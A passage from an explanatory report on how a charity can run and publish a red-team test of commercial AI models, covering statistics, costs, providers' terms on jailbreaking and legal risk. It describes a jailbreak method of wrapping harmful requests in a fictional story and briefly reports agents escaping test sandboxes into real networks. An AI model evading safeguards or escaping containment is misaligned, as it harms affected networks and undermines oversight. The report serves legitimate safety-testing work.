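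Suppose that the charity collects one reply to each of its 400 requests and 20 are harmful, a rate of 5%. Another 400 requests of the same kind would probably give a slightly different rate. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. For a measured rate *p* and *n* independent trials, it is approximately:

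*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The uncertainty here is ±2.1 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 3% to 7%. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many requests. An agent test with 50 tasks would have an uncertainty of about ±6 points at the same failure rate.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger, unseen population of questions. This assumption is generous for a red-team suite, because the charity picked its requests by hand. The interval accounts for luck in which requests the charity picked, but not for the ways real forgers might ask for help that the charity never thought of.

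The formula fails when there are no harmful replies, because it then gives an uncertainty of zero. A better method uses the chance of getting *n* harmless replies in a row, which is (1 − *p*)^*n* if the true failure rate is *p*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*. After 400 harmless replies to 400 requests, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%. At that rate, a product that received a million such requests a day would give about 7,500 harmful replies. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the charity would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure.

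### More prompts or more samples?

With five replies to each request, the charity has 2,000 replies per vendor in each condition. If the replies were all independent, the uncertainty around a 5% failure rate would shrink to ±1 percentage point. But a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again, so a second reply to the same request adds less information than a reply to a new one.

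Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if replies to the same request are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always agree. With *m* replies per request, the number of independent replies that would carry the same information is:

effective sample = total replies / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

The table shows four ways to use 2,000 calls, assuming ρ is 0.5. The charity could replace this value with an estimate from its own data.

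| Requests | Replies to each | Effective sample | Uncertainty around a 5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | ±1.0 points |
| 400 | 5 | 667 | ±1.7 points |
| 100 | 20 | 190 | ±3.1 points |
| 40 | 50 | 78 | ±4.8 points |

All four designs cost about the same in API fees, and adding prompts usually improves precision more than adding samples. But extra prompts take more time to write and check, and they help only if they are really different from each other.

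The charity can get a valid interval without knowing ρ by averaging the five replies to each request and calculating the uncertainty from the spread of the 400 averages. If some requests are close variants of one another, it should average each group first. For the same reason, *n* in the 3/*n* rule should be the number of requests. If all 2,000 replies to 400 requests are harmless, the safe limit is 0.75%, not 0.15%.

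Extra samples still help to catch occasional failures, so five per request is a reasonable compromise for the charity.

### When the judge is the main source of error

Making more API calls doesn't correct a judge's errors. In the earlier example, the judge flagged 7.5% of replies when only 2% were harmful, and the charity corrected the figure using a false-alarm rate of 5.8%. If the charity had estimated that rate from 300 harmless replies, the estimate would have a margin of error of about ±2.6 points. The corrected figure could be anywhere from zero to about 5%, however many replies the charity had collected.

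The charity would do better to have people read every reply that the judge flags. In that example there are 150, which two raters could read in five hours each. This removes the false alarms, apart from the raters' own mistakes. The charity can then estimate how many harmful replies the judge missed from a random sample of the unflagged ones.

### Comparing two models on the same requests

Comparisons are more precise when both models receive the same requests. Suppose model A gives a harmful reply to 32 of the 400 requests and model B to 20, with one reply per request, a gap of 3 percentage points. If the charity treats the two results as separate samples, the 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.4 to 6.4 points, so the models might be equally safe.

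But suppose that 16 of the requests defeated both models, 16 defeated only A, and 4 defeated only B. Only the 20 requests on which the models differed help show which is safer. If the models were equally likely to fail, a split at least this uneven would happen about 1.2% of the time. This calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results. The paired interval for the gap is 0.8 to 5.2 points, which excludes zero. The charity gets this extra precision without sending more requests, provided that it keeps the result for each request as well as the totals.

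### Saving money without changing the result

The simplest way to save money is batch processing, where the customer submits many requests together and accepts a delay. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at half price for batches, Anthropic does the same for Claude Mythos 5.1, and Google Cloud has a half-price tier for Gemini 4 Neon. If the discount covered the three most expensive models in the charity's test, it would save about $480 of the $1,031.

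The provider decides when each batched request runs, so the charity can't guarantee a random order. Batched requests might also pass through different filters from live ones. Sending 50 requests both ways in the pilot would reveal any large difference. Batches don't suit conversations in which each message depends on the last reply.

Prompt caching lets the provider reuse its processing of recent input. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, it could cut the cost of the 20-turn conversation from $1.58 to about $0.60. It would hardly change the cost of the single-message test, where all the input costs only $21. Some test software also caches whole replies. The charity must turn this off, or the five samples could be five copies of the first reply.

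Staged sampling saves calls by stopping early. If the charity stopped sending a request as soon as it got a harmful reply, the share of requests that fail at least once in five attempts would stay the same, but the share of replies that are harmful would change. Suppose 20 requests always fail and the other 380 never do. Five replies to each would give a harmful share of 5%. Stopping early would give about 1%, because the requests that always fail would get one attempt each and the others five. The charity also has to fix its stopping rule in advance, because a tester who keeps sampling until the result looks alarming will often get an alarming result by chance.

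Lowering the reasoning effort can save more than any of these methods, but the test then measures a configuration that customers may not use.

### Free credits from the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have run programmes that give approved outside researchers free API credits. Researchers who accept credits can still choose their questions and publish the answers, unless the programme's terms say otherwise, so credits give the company less influence than a contract that requires its approval before publication.

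Credits granted by a vendor still create a conflict of interest. A tester who hopes for another grant has a reason to soften a harsh finding, and readers can't tell whether that happened. An application may also tell the company who is testing its product and what they are looking for. If the company then gives the account different limits or filters, the results may not apply to ordinary customers. In a comparison, accepting credits from two of the four vendors would make readers wonder whether the other two were treated fairly. A discount open to everybody, like Google's promotional pricing, raises none of these problems.

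For a test like the charity's, credits aren't worth the suspicion they would raise. They would save at most about $2,000 of the $4,600, including the rerun, and none of the money for human raters. But a small organisation may be unable to run a large agent test without credits, and a disclosed conflict of interest is better than no test. A tester that accepts credits should publish the amount and terms of each grant, refuse to give the provider any right of approval, and repeat a random part of the test through an ordinary account that it pays for itself.

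## What do the providers' terms allow?

The terms in force in December 2026 generally let customers run ordinary benchmarks, but OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to attack their safeguards without permission. It is unclear whether the charity may send its 400 harmful requests plainly under these terms. Putting the requests in a fictional story breaks both companies' terms unless the companies agree first.

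A provider's contract usually consists of several documents. The main agreement covers payment, ownership and liability, and requires the customer to follow a usage policy. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), these policies generally prohibit inputs that draw out undesirable outputs, even if the outputs are legal. A tester can therefore breach the contract by asking a lawful question.

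| Vendor and date of terms | May a customer test? | May a customer try to defeat safeguards? | May a customer publish? | Is prior approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (policy of 20 November 2026) | Benchmarking yes, "unsolicited safety testing" no | No | Research is welcome, but a publicity clause restricts the use of OpenAI's name | Yes, for safety tests and attacks |
| Anthropic (policy as of November 2026) | No general ban; plain harmful requests are a grey area | Only with authorisation | The platform rules contain no ban | Yes, for jailbreaking |
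| AWS (terms of 11 May 2026) | Yes, including comparisons | No | Yes, with everything needed to repeat the test; previews are excluded | Not for benchmarks of released services |
| Google (November 2025) | Depends on what the test asks for | Doubtful under its rules on platform abuse | Depends on which Google service the customer buys | No standard research permission |
| xAI and DeepSeek (November 2025) | Depends on what the test asks for | Doubtful under their rules on platform abuse | Depends on the current terms | No standard research permission |

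### What OpenAI bans and permits

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". A later passage about training other models permits "model evaluation and benchmarking". OpenAI defines none of these phrases.

Read broadly, the ban covers every safety test that OpenAI didn't ask for. That would rule out the charity's whole run, even the 200 harmless look-alikes, since their purpose is to measure safety behaviour. The permission wouldn't change this, because it applies only "within these boundaries". It also appears among rules about training rival models, so it may mean only that measuring a model doesn't count as building a competitor.

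A milder reading gives the permission more weight. Evaluating a model commonly includes checking which requests it refuses, so the charity could send its requests plainly and score the answers. "Unsolicited safety testing" would then mean adversarial probing, and only the fictional framing would be prohibited. But the next item already bans circumventing safeguards, so this reading would make the testing ban almost redundant.

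The phrase might also refer to testing other people's systems, since it appears under the heading "Protect people", three items after a ban on breaching "another's system or property". It would then cover someone who used an OpenAI agent to probe a hospital's network uninvited. But most people would call that security testing, and the neighbouring item is about OpenAI's own safeguards.

The broad reading fits the words best, and a cautious tester should assume it applies. OpenAI probably doesn't intend to enforce it fully, since it would forbid a good deal of ordinary academic research on when its models refuse, but a tester still has to rely on the company's restraint.

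OpenAI may grant "specific partners case-by-case exceptions" for otherwise prohibited uses that benefit society, after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. An exception may require written terms, and it covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. OpenAI's only example is national security work.

### When OpenAI's wording changed

OpenAI's rules used to be more permissive for researchers. The website WiredWhite has a copy, saved in July 2024, of an older policy that prohibited users from circumventing safeguards. The policy made exceptions for work that OpenAI supported, such as that of its Red Teaming Network of outside experts, and for research that followed OpenAI's sharing and publication policy.

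| Date | Document | Wording on testing |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 (stored copy) | Usage policy | No circumventing safeguards, except with OpenAI's support or for research under its publication policy |
| May 2025 | Services Agreement | No bypassing protective measures or safety mitigations |
| 29 October 2025 | Usage policy | No unsolicited safety testing and no circumventing safeguards; no research exception |
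| 20 November 2026 | Usage policy | Both bans remain; permission for evaluation and benchmarking appears |

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) already contained both of today's bans, without the research exception. In the changelog, OpenAI described that update as reflecting a universal set of policies across its products. It mentioned neither safety testing nor the exception's removal, so a researcher who read only the changelog would have missed the change.

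The permission for evaluation and benchmarking wasn't in the 2025 text, and OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) doesn't list it as a change. The update's summary covers training restrictions, protections for young people, high-stakes uses, national security and companies that resell access to models. OpenAI presents the whole training passage as a clarification of existing restrictions, which is some evidence that it didn't mean to relax the ban on safety testing.

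OpenAI's main contract for API customers became stricter too. An undated earlier edition of its *Business Terms* had seven restrictions, none specifically about bypassing safeguards. The usage policy covered that instead, and it contained the research exception. By May 2025, OpenAI had banned bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations" in the main contract, now the Services Agreement. The agreement overrides the policies if they conflict, so putting the research exception back into the usage policy would no longer be enough.

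ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to online contracts, dates the current Services Agreement to 1 January 2026. It recorded a small, non-substantive edit to the page's header in May, and the agreement still had the January date when ConductAtlas last checked on 21 October. The ban on bypassing safeguards appears in the edition for US government buyers, approved on 30 April 2026, so the standard edition almost certainly has it too.

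OpenAI's May 2025 agreement protects customers who have signed an individual order form from many later updates. A charity that opens an account online doesn't have this protection, because it accepts each new version by continuing to use the service. The charity should save a dated copy of every document on the day it starts the test, and check for changes before any rerun.

Different terms apply to the ordinary ChatGPT app. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individuals' accounts and forbid users to extract output automatically or bypass safety measures. The rule on automation applies to a journalist who uses a script to operate the app, but not to one who types questions by hand. The usage policy applies in both cases.

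### Publishing results about OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* is the most encouraging of its documents. In it, OpenAI welcomes research publications about the API, saying that the wider world should be able to evaluate its products and understand their weaknesses. Under "misuse potential", it also invites researchers to develop approaches to red-teaming.

The policy is undated, but it is old enough that its sample text for disclosing AI assistance refers to GPT-3, a model from 2020. OpenAI still listed it under *Terms & policies* in June 2026, so a tester can cite it as evidence that OpenAI accepts critical research. But OpenAI may welcome a paper without permitting every experiment behind it. The Services Agreement ranks this policy and the usage policy equally, so its rule for resolving conflicts can't settle a conflict between the two.

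Under the policy, people who post outputs on social media also must not share content that breaks OpenAI's content rules. A transcript of a successful attack would usually break those rules, so scores and short descriptions of failures are safer to post.

Copyright is unlikely to be an obstacle, because under OpenAI's Services Agreement the customer owns the output and OpenAI assigns the customer any rights it has. The publicity clause is more of a problem. It bars each side, without written permission, from using the other's name or logo on its "websites, media, or marketing materials" or making any public statement about their relationship. OpenAI's version of the agreement for government buyers has the same clause.

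OpenAI's "No Publicity" clause seems meant to stop OpenAI and its customers from using each other in their advertising, since it binds both sides and mentions logos and marketing. A literal reading is probably too broad, because it would stop a newspaper with a business subscription to ChatGPT from printing the word "OpenAI" on its website. A report that names GPT-6.2 Astra as the product tested doesn't advertise anything, but putting OpenAI's logo on the cover would be much riskier.

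Readers need to know whether the charity paid for its access or received free credits, but disclosing this falls under the ban on public statements about its relationship with OpenAI. No sensible company would want to be seen suppressing that disclosure, but a tester who accepts credits should still get permission to disclose them written into the grant.

### Anthropic's requirement of prior authorisation

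Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to intentionally bypass its guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Its examples include jailbreaking and prompt injection (planting instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page). The charity's fictional framing is a jailbreak, so it needs authorisation.

Plain requests are harder to classify. Someone who asks how to forge a prescription and accepts the refusal hasn't bypassed anything, but the clause lists "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" as one way of bypassing guardrails, and a plain request arguably does that. Anthropic also tells users that being blocked doesn't by itself indicate a violation. This helps the charity's case a little, though the company was presumably thinking of accidental blocks rather than 400 that were provoked deliberately.

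For some subjects, even asking the question is forbidden. Anthropic's policy bans promoting or facilitating self-harm and gives "soliciting methods" as an example. That wording would cover a charity that posed as a teenager in distress and asked the chatbot for methods, whatever its purpose. The policy exempts journalism and authorised security research in its section on surveillance, and testing computer systems with the owner's consent in its section on hacking. Neither exemption extends to the rule on jailbreaking.

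The policy doesn't explain how to get authorisation for a jailbreak test. It names two schemes that users can apply to, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program, which give approved users "adjusted safeguards" for work that the company's real-time filters might otherwise block. A security company could use the first to analyse malicious code, for example. The policy doesn't describe either scheme as permission to attack the remaining safeguards.

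Joining one could also spoil the charity's test, because an approved account no longer gets the product that ordinary customers get.

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) describes exceptions only for government customers, such as permission to analyse foreign intelligence. There is no published route for outside testers, so the charity has to write to the company and ask. An invitation to a bug bounty would presumably authorise attacks within its scope, but the charity would then have to follow the programme's confidentiality rules.

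Anthropic's policy also covers customers who reach Claude through cloud providers and resellers. Anthropic bans the use of multiple accounts to avoid detection or to send similar inputs that break its policy. Repeating part of a credit-funded test through an account the tester pays for is otherwise good practice, but the tester should make sure that the authorisation names both accounts.

### Benchmark clauses

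A benchmark clause sets conditions on testing a product or publishing the results. Such clauses became notorious in database software. In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, helped publish speed tests in which Oracle's database did badly. Oracle then barred customers from publishing benchmark results without its consent. Other database companies adopted similar terms, which became known as DeWitt clauses.

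Vendors have a fair argument for some control, since a tester can make a fast database look slow by configuring it badly. But a right of consent lets vendors approve flattering results and block the rest, whether or not the tests were sound.

The terms of AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, last updated on 11 May, let customers run "benchmarks or comparative tests or evaluations" of its services and publish the results without asking first. In return, customers must include in the publication, and give to AWS, all the information needed to repeat the test. They must also let AWS test their products and publish the results, even if the terms of those products forbid it.

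A blog post republished by Hacklines suggests that the second condition could work against DeWitt clauses. A database company that uses AWS but forbids benchmarks of its own product would have agreed to let Amazon publish them anyway. The author compares the effect to copyleft, a licensing rule that requires people who build on free software to share their work on the same terms. Agreeing to the condition is a real concession for a rival AI laboratory or a security vendor, but not for a charity that sells no software.

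The duty to publish everything needed to repeat a test is harder to meet for a red-teamer than for someone timing a database. Read literally, it would require the charity to publish its attack template and all 400 harmful requests, which responsible testers often withhold. The charity could ask AWS to accept the sensitive files privately while the public version describes them in general terms, but it would need that agreement in writing.

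The clause doesn't permit attacks either. AWS requires customers who use its AI services, including other companies' models, to follow its Responsible AI Policy, which forbids users to "intentionally circumvent safety filters" or to prompt models to act in ways that violate AWS's policies. The ban on such prompts is broader than Anthropic's rule because it can cover a plain request without any trick. A customer may therefore publish a benchmark of how a model on AWS handles harmless requests, but may not be allowed to run a similar benchmark with harmful ones.

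Claude customers on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to various companies' models, have to follow both Amazon's and Anthropic's rules. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, automated checks look for breaches of Amazon's policies and the model provider's policy. Amazon's checks could still flag a tester who has permission only from Anthropic.

Unreleased products have stricter terms. AWS claims ownership of everything customers observe while testing a preview, treats it as confidential, and lets customers use it only for their own internal evaluation. The charity should leave anything labelled "beta" or "preview" out of a test it hopes to publish.

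Google Cloud's terms have also included a benchmark clause. Whether it applies to a test of Gemini depends on how the tester buys access, since Google sells it both through Google Cloud and through a separate Gemini API. The charity based its cost estimate on Google Cloud's prices, so it should read the current clause before publishing. If it switched to the Gemini API to save money, it would have to read a different set of documents.

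### Google, xAI and DeepSeek

Even finding the right documents can be difficult. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025 and compared them category by category in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*. They found Google's terms the hardest to identify. Google had one set of terms for the Gemini API, another for its APIs in general, and a separate policy on prohibited uses of generative AI.

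All five providers had rules against abusing their platforms. These rules often covered breaching guardrails, evading bans and coordinating malicious activity, but their detail varied a lot. Anthropic's terms were the most extensive, followed by OpenAI's, while Google's and DeepSeek's were broad and short. Vague terms give a tester less to cite if the company objects, though they may look more permissive.

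The comparison also helps the charity choose requests that all four of its vendors forbid. Davidson and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all had rules against fraud, so a request to forge a prescription is a good choice. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had specific rules on developing weapons. xAI (now SpaceXAI) was the only one of the five without a specific rule on harmful content such as bullying or the promotion of suicide. If Grok answered a request in that category, the charity could fairly call the answer harmful, but it would need to check the current policy before saying that Grok had broken the company's own rules.

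Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms they studied would prohibit research on breaching guardrails, although they consider this research critically important. Their conclusion matches the text of OpenAI's policy at the time but overstates the restriction in Anthropic's current policy, which forbids jailbreaking only without authorisation. They also point out that OpenAI requires its approval for national security uses, which could include projects funded by defence agencies, and that they found no link for requesting that approval.

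### Bans on building competing models

Most providers also restrict the use of their models to build rivals. In early August 2025, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in breach of terms that barred customers from building competing products or training competing models. According to Wired, OpenAI had connected Claude to internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing and safety-related prompts. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard in the industry.

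Anthropic largely agreed on that point and said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Even in a dispute with its closest rival, Anthropic treated evaluation as separate from competition. But this statement was about one large company, and it doesn't give a charity any rights. Evaluation and competition are also hard to separate in practice, since a laboratory that learns where Claude beats its own model will naturally try to close the gap.

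OpenAI's policy of November 2026 is intended to restrict training. Customers may not use OpenAI's models or outputs to produce training material, including scores, labels and rankings, for models meant as substitutes. The company's stated reason is that training on its outputs can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. The rule applies to people who supply such material even if they never train a model themselves. It also covers outputs first collected for an evaluation and later passed on for training.

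This restriction could apply even to a charity that has no interest in building a model. Suppose the charity uses GPT-6.2 Sol as its judge and sends Google the scored Gemini replies so that Google can fix the failures. If Google trains Gemini on those scores, the charity may have supplied OpenAI's output as a training signal for a competitor. The charity could avoid this by sending Google the human ratings instead, or by using a judge whose licence permits training on its output.

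Testers who train their own judges face a similar difficulty. OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement lets customers train classifiers on its models' outputs only if they don't distribute the classifiers or offer them commercially. A team that wanted to release a free classifier, as HarmBench did, couldn't rely on that exception. Anthropic's broader rule requires authorisation to train any AI model on Claude's outputs, even one that doesn't compete with Claude.

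Neither rule prevents the charity from publishing a table of scores. Publishing thousands of raw replies is risky because anybody could download them and train a model on them. A licence forbidding such training would at least show that the charity wasn't supplying the replies for it.

### Applying the terms to the 400 requests

Each vendor's share of the charity's test is 6,000 replies. The terms treat the four parts of the test differently.

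| Part of the test | Replies per vendor | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless look-alikes, sent plainly | 1,000 | Allowed, unless the whole run counts as unsolicited safety testing | Allowed |
| Harmless look-alikes inside the story template | 1,000 | The same | Probably allowed, since they ask for nothing harmful |
| Harmful requests, sent plainly | 2,000 | Barred on the broad reading; arguable on the milder one | Unclear |
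| Harmful requests inside the story template | 2,000 | Barred without an exception | Barred without authorisation |

To stay clearly within the terms, the charity has to ask each company for permission. Its letter should list the accounts, models, dates, number of calls and types of attack, because OpenAI's exceptions cover only the approved use. The charity should also ask each company to leave the accounts' filters unchanged and to confirm that it doesn't claim a right to approve the results. The charity doesn't need to share its prompts, and doing so would weaken the test.

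Asking for permission has a drawback even when the company says yes, because it reveals who is testing the product, as an application for free credits does. A refusal or a long silence is worse. If two of the four vendors agree and two never reply, the charity can publish only half of its comparison. When a permission rule has no deadline, any vendor can block publication of its results by not replying, and the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to do so.

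The charity could split the work so that no vendor could block all of it by ignoring a letter. It might run the look-alikes first and publish the over-refusal rates, then send the plain harmful requests after taking legal advice, and use the fictional framing only with vendors that agree to it. The study would be thinner as a result. The charity could also publish which companies it asked and what each replied, so that readers know why some columns are empty.

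Companies have a serious reason to restrict attacks. Anthropic says its policy is meant to keep its products from contributing to real-world harm, and to a provider, a charity's 400 requests look much like a criminal's. If typing "this is research" exempted anyone from the rules, criminals would type it too. That is a good reason to make testers identify themselves, but a poor reason for OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing, which, read broadly, covers testers who give their names, use no tricks and publish nothing dangerous.

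Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would explicitly permit research with ethical oversight, modelled on academic licences for commercial software and datasets. With a common text, testers wouldn't have to negotiate with each vendor separately and could run the same attacks on every product in a comparison. The oversight requirement is the weak point, because most newspapers and small charities don't have ethics boards that can vouch for a project, as universities do. An addendum written for academics could therefore leave out many of the people who test without an invitation. Registering a named tester and a written plan before testing would suit them better.

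## What can happen to a tester who breaks the terms, and who offers protection?

If the charity sends its 400 harmful requests inside the story template without permission, it breaks OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms. If the companies react at all, they will most likely close its accounts. They could also sue for breach of contract or accuse the charity of breaking anti-hacking laws. Some of the replies might be illegal to create or keep even if the companies had approved the test.

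Testers need separate protection against each risk. A company that promises not to sue a tester can still close the tester's account, and no company can give a tester permission to commit a crime.

### Losing the account

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a March 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 co-authors, examined the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. To the authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney doing so most often. The authors withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, so readers can't tell how many suspensions there were or whether each was unfair.

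The one case they described involved a co-author, the artist Reid Southen, who had reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". The company repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds soon cost hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

Banned users had few ways to object. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their policies.

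The paper also describes what its authors had heard from colleagues in informal conversations. Some researchers picked safer subjects, such as text attacks instead of offensive images, or shared their findings only with friends. These accounts leave out anyone whom the risk had deterred from testing at all. They are good evidence that the problem existed in 2024, but not of how common it was.

If a vendor banned the charity halfway through its test run, the charity would have incomplete results for that vendor. A ban would do more damage to a university laboratory that depends on the same account for testing and all its other work.

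A tester who sues to recover an account is unlikely to win, because the terms usually let the provider close it. Section 230, a US law that shields online services from many claims over how they handle other people's content, can be another obstacle. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reports that a US appeals court recently relied on it to reject a Canadian news site's claim that Meta broke their agreement by cancelling its Facebook account. An AI company might struggle to use the same defence, since it doesn't publish a tester's prompts.

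### A claim for breach of contract

In the most relevant lawsuit, the social network X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, in 2023. CCDH had used software to collect posts from X and published reports criticising the platform for hate speech and misinformation. X's claims included breach of contract and violation of the main US anti-hacking law, according to Nayar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that supported CCDH in court.

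A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp.'s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* reports. X wanted CCDH to pay for the money it lost when advertisers left after reading CCDH's reports. It hadn't sued for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. The judge concluded that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech. The institute, which supported CCDH, had argued that companies shouldn't be able to use a contract claim to recover money lost through criticism.

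X appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the case on 30 September 2026. *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* (Atkins, 2026) reports that one judge questioned X's theory of contract damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information. Judges' questions don't always predict their decision, and no ruling had been reported by early December. A ruling for CCDH would matter a great deal to AI testers because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in California.

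The charity's position would be similar in that any serious loss to OpenAI would come from customers reading a true report. The charity's requests would cost OpenAI almost nothing, and the charity would pay for them. But OpenAI could argue that CCDH only copied posts that were already public, while the charity got around a safeguard and produced dangerous text. OpenAI could also ask for a court order against further testing instead of damages.

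Defending even a weak legal claim can ruin a small organisation. X has also sued Media Matters, another group that criticised it, in several countries. Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025) reports that the Ninth Circuit overturned an order blocking X's cases in Ireland and Singapore because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it. Media Matters said it had already spent millions of dollars. A charity with a $4,600 testing budget might withdraw an accurate report if it received a lawyer's letter.

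### Does breaking the terms count as hacking?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US law from 1986, prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access a user has. It allows criminal charges and private lawsuits. The question for a red-teamer is whether a paying customer loses authorisation by breaking the terms.

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had used a valid login to look up a number plate for money. The Court held that the search didn't violate the CFAA, despite its improper purpose, because the officer was entitled to use that part of the database. The charity could make the same argument, since it has a paid key to the API and uses it only to send text and receive replies. But the Court left open whether a contract, as well as a technical barrier, can put part of a computer off limits.

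The argument gets much weaker after a ban. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook sent it a letter telling it to stop. If OpenAI closes the charity's account and tells it to stay away, the charity shouldn't open another without legal advice.

The Ninth Circuit again read the CFAA narrowly on 4 August 2026. Amazon had told the AI company Perplexity to keep its Comet browser agent out of Amazon's systems. A lower court had ordered Perplexity to comply, but the appeals court cancelled the order, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*. Comet works through the user's own browser, and Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. It also warned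 that a broader reading would stray far from the law's anti-hacking purpose and could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

That reasoning helps testers who only send text to a chatbot, but it could hurt those who test agents. If an agent escapes a badly isolated test and enters a real company's network, as happened several times in 2026, the person who directed the agent may be the one who "accessed" the network. The CFAA covers only intentional access, so a tester who honestly believed the environment was closed would have a defence. The court limited its ruling to the facts before it.

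### The Justice Department's policy

In 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. It defined such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. The researcher must try to avoid harming anyone and use the findings mainly to promote security or safety.

The policy may not cover much of AI red-teaming, because a prosecutor might not count every serious failure as a security flaw. An agent that can be made to leak a user's passwords clearly has one, but a chatbot that can be made to encourage a teenager's eating disorder might not qualify. Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at the bug-bounty company HackerOne, said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good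 faith’ AI research*. HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI but hadn't received it by January 2026.

The policy also binds only federal prosecutors. State prosecutors can still bring charges under state law, and a company can still sue.

### Is a jailbreak like picking a lock?

Section 1201 of US copyright law, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Software can be copyrighted, so researchers worried that a jailbreak might count as circumvention. They already had some reason for concern. According to Longpre and colleagues, when the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, the company tried to have the case dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

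The US Copyright Office considers exemptions to section 1201 every three years. Jonathan Weiss, a member of the public, petitioned for one covering research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and others asked the Office to extend it to research on other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer-crime section wrote to stress the value of such research. The federal telecommunications agency supported an exemption, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

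The Office refused in October 2024, but its reasons favoured the researchers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation* (2024) concluded that the methods they described probably didn't violate section 1201 in the first place:

- **New accounts.** A researcher who opens another account after a ban still logs in with valid credentials. Most district courts have held that this isn't circumvention.
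- **Rate limits.** These limit how many requests a customer can send in a given time. Software that waits before trying again is complying with the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how to write it.
- **Guardrails.** A safety filter doesn't work like a password, because a user doesn't have to supply anything in particular to get past it. A nearly infinite variety of prompts will pass.

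When the U.S. Copyright Office denied a proposed exemption for AI security research, it found that the real obstacles were the providers' terms and their control over accounts, neither of which it could change. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson of the Office said the refusal wasn't a statement about the policy behind the research.

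Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* argues that researchers can now cite the Copyright Office's decision if a company threatens them under section 1201. But the Office based its view on what it called a thin record, and a court could disagree. Breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security is probably still illegal. The Office also stressed that it wasn't approving of opening new accounts after a ban, which could still support a CFAA claim.

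The next round of exemptions is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets deadlines of 7 December 2026 for supporters' first comments and 22 February 2027 for opponents' replies. The Office intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will review more fully, so the exemption for security research should continue. A new exemption for AI wouldn't help the charity much, because the charity's test involves no encryption and the Office already considers jailbreak prompts to be outside section 1201.

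### British and European law

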